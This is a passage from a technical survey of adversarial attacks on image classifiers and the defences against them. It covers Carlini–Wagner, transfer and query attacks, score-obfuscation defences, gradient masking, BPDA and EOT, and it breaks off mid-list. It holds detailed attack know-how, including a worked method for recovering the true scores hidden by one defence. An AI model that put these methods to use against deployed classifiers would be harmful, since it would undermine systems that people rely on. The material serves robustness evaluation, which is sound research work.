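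The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit before widening the gap no longer lowers the penalty. At κ = 0, the search can stop at the decision boundary, where a slight difference in the classifier may restore the correct label. A larger κ produces a larger perturbation that is more likely to cause the same misclassification in another network.

The attack can start from several random points near the original image, as PGD does. It also rounds the result to the 256 levels that an image file allows, then adjusts individual values if the rounded image is no longer misclassified.

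The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change. Gradient descent therefore tends to shrink one value while another grows, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ, which they lowered by 10% after each successful round.

When they targeted every wrong class and kept the easiest, the average ℓ2 distance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet it was 0.32, compared with 0.91. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, however, iterative FGSM with a search over ε did better, averaging 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for their attack. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were also typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

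### Changing as few pixels as possible

Sparse attacks minimise the ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes two pixels at a time. At each step it uses the gradients of the logits to score every pair of pixels, and picks the pair that best raises the target class's logit while lowering the others. It sets those pixels to an extreme value and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Searching over pairs is too slow for ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations.

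Their own ℓ0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change and runs the ℓ2 attack. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least, estimated by multiplying its change by its gradient, and repeats both steps until the ℓ2 attack fails. With random targets on CIFAR-10, it had to change 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the logit-based version of JSMA.

### Faster successors

The Carlini–Wagner attack takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole optimisation for each value of c. Later attacks instead adjust the distance during a single run.

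Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced the DDN attack in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. DDN uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction, then rescales the perturbation to a set ℓ2 length. This length shrinks slightly if the current image is adversarial and grows slightly if it isn't, so the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary. They reported perturbations comparable in size to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack in as few as 100 steps.

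*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which extends the idea of an adaptive limit to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN starts from the original image with no limit on the perturbation. It then alternates between tightening the limit, ε, while the image is adversarial and moving the image towards misclassification within the current ε (*HO-FMN*, 2024).

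FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses DeepFool's linear approximation, but it accounts for the limits on pixel values when it projects onto the estimated boundary, and it pulls each step towards the original image. After a success it moves part of the way back and searches again, whereas DeepFool stops at the first crossing. FAB works with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports that it reaches small distances quickly. The attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) first reaches the boundary fast, then moves along it to reduce the distance.

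### How the attacks compare

Researchers used to test each new attack with their own networks, settings and computing limits, so the published claims are hard to compare. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. Its software counts the passes from outside the attack and keeps the adversarial example closest to the original image, even if the attack's own code would return a worse one. The tests used five networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set and four on 5,000 ImageNet images.

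To include fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each one with up to ten values of the budget ε per image. They doubled ε after a failure or halved it after a success until they had bracketed the smallest successful value, then narrowed the range by binary search. All these runs shared the same 2,000 passes.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack's accuracy curve with the curve obtained by taking the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. With A for the area under the attack's curve, A* for the area under the best curve, ρ₀ for clean accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, it is

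optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known distance on every image. The table gives ℓ2 results averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, for one implementation of each attack.

| Attack | Optimality | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over ε | 92.9% | 1,530 |
| FMN | 90.8% | 1,996 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.8% | 1,826 |
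| FAB | 75.4% | 1,732 |
| DeepFool | 40.6% | 511 |

The limit puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues had to run it for far fewer steps than usual. Its score measures its performance with limited computation, and it might do better in a longer run.

FAB's low average comes almost entirely from one network, by Xiao and colleagues, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB scored 1.2% there and DeepFool 0.9%, while DDN scored 83.2% and Auto-PGD 92.8%. On the other four networks FAB averaged 94.0%, close to DDN's 95.3%. FAB and DeepFool probably did badly because they use the gradient's size to estimate the distance to the boundary, and on this network the estimate is badly wrong. FAB still changed the label of 98.2% of the images, but with far larger perturbations than necessary. DDN and Auto-PGD rely less on the gradient's size, and Cinà and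 colleagues note that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient in some way.

The ranking depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%, ahead of the best minimum-norm attack, PDPGD, at 90.8%. For ℓ0, a specialised attack called σ-zero scored 98.4% and FMN scored 85.3%. The choice of software can matter even more. In ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, but one library's version scored 25.6% because the library's default of five restarts used up the passes before the search reached small budgets.

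No attack scored 100% on average, which suggests combining them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used 17 robust networks to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks, then tested them on 13 others. They also converted Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its radius as it runs. Their largest combination used 12,000 passes per image, and they compared it with AutoAttack at AutoAttack's usual perturbation budgets. In ℓ2, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. In ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five networks and was 0.2 points weaker on average, even though AutoAttack used at most 6,691 passes per image on these networks.

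### When distances are more useful than a fixed budget

Distances are most useful when there is no good reason to prefer one budget, because the order of two defences can depend on the budget chosen. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ examples with one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first had 70.3% robust accuracy and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second network had a slightly larger area under its whole curve. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 changed rank by at least five places.

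A single area score doesn't settle such comparisons either, because it gives weight to large budgets that may be irrelevant to a particular use and can hide a weakness at small ones. An evaluator can use the curve itself to examine the budgets relevant to that use.

Measuring distances also helps to reveal a faulty attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails on many images has a flaw in its method or settings. With a fixed limit, the same failures could be mistaken for robustness. If a new defence's curve is below an older one's after a test that takes little compute, an evaluator can reject the new defence without further testing, because more attacks can only lower its curve.

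A strong fixed-budget attack usually tests a claim about one stated budget more directly than a minimum-norm attack does, and in ℓ∞ it is often stronger. Minimum-norm attacks are also awkward to use on randomised defences, because an image near the boundary may change label from one draw to the next and so has no single distance to it. Scionis and colleagues add that their combinations contain only white-box gradient-based attacks, so these combinations do not reliably evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts.

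## Attacks when the model's gradients are not available

Almost all the attacks described so far need the classifier's weights. A black-box attacker, such as a customer of an online image-classification service, does not have them. The attacker can compute gradients on a different network and hope that the resulting image also fools the target, or can use the scores that the target returns.

### Transfer from a substitute

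A transfer attack runs PGD or a similar method on a substitute, a network whose weights the attacker does have, and submits the finished image to the target. It works because networks trained for the same task respond to partly the same changes, and a weak resemblance is enough. Take the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, where the sign perturbation shifted the score by 0.96 and a typical random one by 0.017. Suppose the substitute's weights agree in sign with the target's at only 60% of positions. Then 60% of the terms move the right way and 40% the wrong way, and the score shifts by

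(0.6 − 0.4) × 0.96 ≈ 0.19

This is still about 11 times the typical random shift.

A stronger attack on the substitute can transfer less well to other networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images to fool a ResNet-50, the substitute, and tested them on other networks. Ten steps of iterative FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 far more often than one step did, but fooled the other networks less often. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details specific to the substitute. Attackers can reduce this overfitting in several ways.

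Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so that one unusual gradient cannot redirect the attack. With a decay factor β, each step computes

gᵗ⁺¹ = β · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

and moves every value by α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹). A second device resizes the image at random before each gradient computation and pads it back to a fixed size. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the picture and depends less on exact pixel positions. An ensemble applies the same idea to networks. The attacker combines the losses of several substitutes and follows the gradient of the total, which favours changes that work on all of them.

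The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified at a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50. The last attack, OPS, was the best of the input-transformation methods. It accumulates gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, so each step takes more computation.

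| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Average of seven other ordinary networks | ViT (one of the seven) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| With momentum and resizing | 98.7% | 50.9% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

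These figures count every wrong answer, including any the network would have given without an attack. That probably explains why the last column starts near 40% and hardly changes until OPS. Evaluators also use transfer attacks to check for gradient masking, because a transfer attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails is a sign of it.

### Adversarially trained substitutes

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) asked whether adversarially trained networks make better substitutes. They assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, all in both versions. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255, using momentum and gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels of each image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy,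 so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained substitutes did better than ordinary ones by 35 points against adversarially trained targets and by six points against ordinary targets. Transfer tests of an adversarially trained network should therefore include an adversarially trained substitute. The choice of substitute matters much less for a defence built around an ordinary classifier.

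Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same object-level features. In their example, the adversarially trained network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network responded to feather texture and patches of background. If so, a perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect many networks. This explanation fits the numbers, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

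The 13.16% figure is weak evidence about well-trained robust networks. Awad and colleagues trained at a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of their attack budget, and 20 steps of white-box PGD at 5/255 already reduced each of the 36 networks to below 13% accuracy.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns its class probabilities, an attacker can measure how they respond to small changes. Write f(x) for the lead of the correct class, its probability minus the highest of the others. This is the margin loss with the sign reversed and probabilities in place of logits, so the attacker wants to push f below zero. The finite-difference method changes one input value at a time:

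∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x)) / μ

Here μ is a small step and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. One gradient takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. Twenty steps of PGD would need about 61,000 queries for the CIFAR-10 image and about three million for the ImageNet image.

A cheaper estimator changes all the values at once, along m random directions u₁ to u_m drawn from a normal distribution. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give its usual form:

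ĝ = (1/m) Σ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] · uⱼ

For small μ, the term in square brackets is the slope of f along uⱼ. Directions with a steep slope get a large weight, and their components perpendicular to the gradient tend to cancel in the average. On average, ĝ equals the gradient of a slightly blurred version of f. With m = 50, each estimate takes 51 queries, so 20 steps take 1,020.

The estimate is very noisy. With m directions and n input values, its cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(m / (m + n)), which for 50 directions is 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. Later attacks therefore exploit structure to reduce the number of queries. The Bandit attack, for example, uses the spatial structure of images and reuses earlier estimates, because successive gradients are similar. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on undefended networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries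 per image, it succeeded on 98.03% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.05% of ImageNet images. Successful attacks took an average of 186 queries on CIFAR-10 and 252 on ImageNet.

### Square Attack

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, proposes a change, checks whether the lead has fallen, and keeps the change only if it has. The ℓ∞ version in *Square Attack* (2019) works like this:

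1. Start from a pattern of stripes in which every value has moved by +ε or −ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel.
3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the lead of the correct class is smaller than before, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

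Square Attack uses one query to test each proposed change. Its perturbation uses the full budget almost everywhere, as FGSM's does, and a uniform block works well against convolutional networks because they respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. In Javeri and colleagues' tests, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of 112 queries and on 99.47% of ImageNet images after an average of 134, beating the Bandit attack on both success rate and number of queries.

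Square Attack compares the model's scores before and after large changes to the image, so it still works when the local gradient is zero or uninformative. It relies on the image being closer to misclassification whenever the reported margin between the correct class and the runner-up shrinks. Defenders have tried to stop the attack by breaking that relationship.

### Noise and misleading score curves

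The simplest defence of this kind adds random noise to the input or the returned scores, so that the attacker often keeps bad changes and discards good ones. Input noise also reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), noise of size 0.01 made a WideResNet-50 misclassify 2.6% of a set of ImageNet images that the paper's networks had classified correctly without noise. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the results of repeated queries, but the attack then needs more queries.

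Chen and colleagues' defence from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), leaves the label alone and falsifies the lead. Its linear version divides the range of possible leads into intervals of width τ and reverses the order within each one. For a true lead L it displays

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With τ = 6, a true lead of 8 appears as 10 and a true lead of 7 as 11, so progress looks like failure. But an attacker who notices this can keep the changes that raise the displayed lead. A second version replaces the straight segments with a wave that rises in some places and falls in others. Fu and colleagues attacked it with a search that switches direction whenever it has made no progress for 23 steps.

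### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' own proposal aims to defeat searches in both directions. It again divides the range into intervals of width τ, and cuts each interval into thin strips that alternate between two rules. If b is the bottom of the interval and r = L − b, the displayed lead is

b + hτ + (1 − h)r on the upper branch, or b + hτ − hr on the lower branch

The displayed lead rises with the true lead on the upper branch and falls on the lower one. With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an image with a true lead of 8.7 has a displayed lead of 9.69. A candidate with a true lead of 8.6 falls in a lower strip, where its displayed lead is 7.02, so the search accepts it. Candidates at 8.5 and 8.35 are closer to success, but their displayed leads are 9.55 and 7.10. Both are above 7.02, so the search rejects them and gets stuck.

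The table shows the accuracy of the WideResNet-50 under four versions of Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Random acceptance keeps a worse candidate half the time, and annealing does so less often as the run goes on.

| Search rule | No defence | Input noise 0.01 | AAA, wave | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
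| Direction switching | 5.9% | 55.5% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Random acceptance | 36.4% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Direction switching breaks the linear version of AAA and weakens the wave version. Averaging repeated answers is the obvious attack on noise, but none of the rules does this, so the noise column doesn't test it. Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, but that figure comes from a weak annealing search, which left even the undefended network with 58.1%.

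Fu and colleagues also prove that standard search is very unlikely to succeed against a version that picks the branch at random, even with unlimited queries. They don't recommend this version, because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then follow the larger one, which always rises with the true lead. They estimate that this takes about five queries per candidate, although two equally likely values both appear after three queries on average.

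An attacker who knows τ and h doesn't need to repeat queries, even against the recommended version. The upper branch never displays less than b + hτ and the lower branch never displays more, and both stay inside their interval. The displayed value therefore reveals the branch, and simple algebra recovers the true lead. A displayed lead of 7.02 lies between 6 and 12 and below 7.8, so the true lead is

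6 + (7.8 − 7.02) / 0.3 = 8.6

None of the four search rules in the table does this. The protection depends on keeping two numbers secret, because once the true leads are restored, standard Square Attack works as it does on the undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

### The gradient-confusion defence

Javeri and colleagues' gradient-confusion defence computes how the network's logits depend on the image, then searches for a probability vector that makes the apparent gradient of the lead point away from the true one. The search keeps the label the same and limits the total change in the probabilities. The defence requires no retraining, but it needs access to the network's internals and slows classification by about 15%. It also distorts the scores for honest users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, about twice as much as under AAA.

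It lowered Square Attack's ℓ∞ success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%, compared with 43.41% for AAA and 80.52% for input noise. On an ImageNet transformer, it lowered the rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA did better, at 26.74%.

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on the same transformer. One averages ten outputs per query, and the other is a search that reverses direction when progress stalls. The better of the two raised the success rate against AAA to 40.53%. Against gradient confusion, the two attacks reached 24.04% and 30.12%, both below the ordinary attack's 33.83%. Averaging cannot help against gradient confusion, because the defence is deterministic and returns the same output all ten times. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is poor evidence of robustness, and neither of these attacks is designed to reconstruct the true scores.

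The measured angles also do not rule out a better attack. Across 100 queries on each of ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small step along the apparent gradient still reduces the true lead if the angle is below 90 degrees, and at 28 degrees it does so 88% as fast as a step in the ideal direction. The limit of 1,000 queries also matters, since AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000.

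### Attackers who do not need the scores

AAA, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion are designed to return the original classifier's label for every image, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended system. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the network itself, which usually reduces an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to 0% at the standard budgets.

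An attacker with a good substitute does not need the target's scores either, because the search runs entirely on the substitute and the target receives only the finished image. OPS fooled seven ordinary networks 96.5% of the time on average, and reshaping their scores without changing the labels would not have changed those results. Input noise can change the label, but its effect on a finished adversarial example cannot be inferred from its effect on a search.

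Some query-based attacks read only the predicted label and locate the decision boundary by finding where the label changes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on these attacks. Such attacks are often less efficient than score-based ones, so hiding or distorting the scores can still make an attacker use more queries.

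## How a defence can disable gradients without removing adversarial examples

A defence that falsifies its scores makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing any of them. A defence can have a similar effect on a white-box attacker by making the network's gradients useless. PGD then fails and measured robust accuracy rises, although images that fool the network still lie within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016).

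On an ordinary network, the loss rises fairly steadily along a straight line from an image to a nearby adversarial example, so an attacker can use the gradient to choose a direction. If a defence turns this slope into a staircase, the loss still reaches the same height at the same place, but the gradient is zero on every step. Masking can also leave gradients that are non-zero but random, or that point in an unhelpful direction.

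### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for training a small network to copy a larger one. Their version keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature T to the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence works as follows:

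1. Train a network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

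The derivative of each probability with respect to a pixel contains the factor 1/T, so for given logits a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to the image. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's weights to preserve this low sensitivity at temperature 1, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

Their tests seemed to confirm it. They ran JSMA, the sparse attack described earlier, on 900 combinations of image and target class per dataset and let it change up to 112 input values. With T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.37 points. The gradients also became far smaller, and their average size exceeded 0.001 for only 172 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with distillation, compared with 4,763 without it.

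Carlini and Wagner traced these results to the change in temperature. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Take an image with only two plausible classes, whose logits differ by 2 after division by 100. At the training temperature, the correct class has a probability of 0.88 and the other class 0.12. At test time nothing divides the logits, so the gap is 200 and the other class's probability is about

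exp(−200) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds this probability to zero and p_y to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes

−(1 − 1) ∇ₓz_y + 0 · ∇ₓzᵢ = 0

This is the same failure as on Atzmon and colleagues' network. As there, rescaling the logits changes no decisions, so the adversarial examples remain.

### How attackers got round distillation

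The simplest repair is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. In the example, this reduces the gap from 200 to 2, and 1 − p_y becomes 0.12 instead of zero. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) applied this repair in a modified JSMA. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images. These results give no sign that distillation added protection, but they don't show that it made the network weaker, because the attack was tuned for distilled networks.

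JSMA's original version computes gradients from the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem, but it fails on distilled networks for another reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, even those of classes with almost no chance of being chosen. It may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15. Distillation enlarges the logits and makes such mistakes more common.

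Carlini and Wagner's later attack, described above, uses the difference between logits as its penalty, so it needs neither the softmax nor the value of T. It succeeded on every image under all three norms. The table gives the average distances for randomly chosen targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
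| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. On CIFAR-10, it increased the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by more than three quarters, which is more than that conclusion suggests, but the distances remained small. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.023, below the usual budget of 0.031. When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong class, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.36, below the usual budget of 0.5. Raising the temperature didn't help either. Across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, its correlation with average distance was −0.05.

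Attackers can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested FGSM on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when it used a distilled network's own gradients, but examples made on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature. Carlini and Wagner also made high-confidence examples on an ordinary network, and all of them fooled a distilled one when the confidence parameter κ was 40. A κ of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

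Dividing the logits by T restores the gradients, but Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still performs poorly on distilled networks afterwards, and they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

The same rounding error can arise without distillation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two kinds of network trained on voting data. These networks often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The standard DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, so it would not work on these networks, which have only two classes.

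### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a remedy for each. In the first kind, shattered gradients, the gradient is missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.

Suppose a preprocessing step g rounds each pixel value before the classifier f receives the image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original image is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the derivative of g. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the product is useless to a gradient-based attack.

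Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence as it is, but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Many preprocessing steps are meant to leave the picture almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the identity function is a natural substitute. Its derivative is 1, which gives

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker passes the image through g, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

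For example, suppose g rounds x to the nearest tenth and the loss is u², where u = g(x) is the classifier's input. At x = 0.44, u is 0.4. The true derivative of the loss with respect to x is zero, but BPDA gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the attacker increases x. Once x passes 0.45, u jumps to 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

The identity is a special case of a method that works for a layer fⁱ anywhere in the network. The attacker finds a differentiable function s with s(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), then uses fⁱ in the forward pass and the derivative of s in the backward pass. This also works for steps whose output is very different from their input, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

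The forward pass must use the real defence because the defence determines the image that the classifier receives, and the classifier's gradient depends on that image. The attacker also needs the real forward pass to check whether the current perturbation works. Using the identity in both passes would mean attacking the undefended classifier and hoping that the result transfers. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a purification defence, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only in the backward pass.

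BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than one that uses exact gradients. A step may go in the wrong direction, but the attack succeeds if the steps are useful on average. BPDA can also help when a layer is differentiable but its own gradient gives a poor search direction.

### Random gradients and EOT

Some defences add randomness each time they classify an image, for example by resizing it by a random amount or, as in stochastic activation pruning, by switching off random parts of the network. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, so an attacker who computes it once may follow a direction that works only for that run.

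Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average behaviour instead. If t is a random transformation from the distribution 𝒯, the attacker increases the expected loss. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(x)))

Averaging the gradient over k random draws preserves the part that all the draws share. The independent variations tend to cancel, so the standard deviation of the remaining noise falls in proportion to 1/√k. Suppose one entry of the gradient has a true average of 0.1, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often the attacker gets the sign of that entry right.

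| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many draws, and therefore four times as much computation. But the attacker rarely needs every sign to be correct. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, they compute a BPDA gradient for each draw and average the results.

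### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

A defence may run an optimisation loop before classifying the image, with each step taking the previous step's output as input. Differentiating through the whole loop multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold. The gradient exists in both cases, but an attack can rarely use it.

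Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defended system's output is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the attacker can run gradient descent on z without differentiating g. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the nearest picture that a generative model G can produce. Here the natural choice for h is G itself, and the attacker minimises

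‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The resulting picture is already an output of the generator, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged.

The method works only if the loop does what its designers intended. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and moves many of these pictures, so the attack fails on the real system. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against it instead, with only partial success. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, because differentiating through its long computation was impractical. The type of obfuscation therefore helps an attacker choose a technique but doesn't determine the choice.

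### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each defence under its own stated threat model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

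Each of the six defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only partially, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was a variant that also trains on examples made with an earlier network.

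The sample covers one conference in one year, so the proportion may not hold for defences in general. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial images that its developers had not intended as a defence, and high-confidence examples made without knowledge of the detector fooled it. Even so, reviewers had accepted all of this work, and most of the developers had tried their own white-box attacks, but their tests had missed large weaknesses.

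### Masking that nobody designed

Training can also mask gradients in a network with no unusual components. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. When training used ε = 0.15, a direct FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 fooled the network on 10.12% of images, while examples made on a substitute model fooled it on 38.54%. Training had weakened the direct attack much more than it had reduced the number of adversarial examples. When training used ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so most of the gap had disappeared.

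*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likens this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. Adversarial training rewards a network for withstanding the attack used in training. The network can earn that reward by becoming robust or by weakening the attack, and the designers may not notice which has happened.

Label smoothing can also mask gradients. It trains the network to give the correct class a probability such as 90% instead of 100%. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), this can inflate measured robustness without shattering the gradients, randomising them or shrinking them to nothing, so it falls outside Athalye and colleagues' three kinds of masking. The paper proposes an attack that takes its direction partly from a similar model without masking.

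### Five warning signs

Because masking can be accidental, developers need ways to notice it. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

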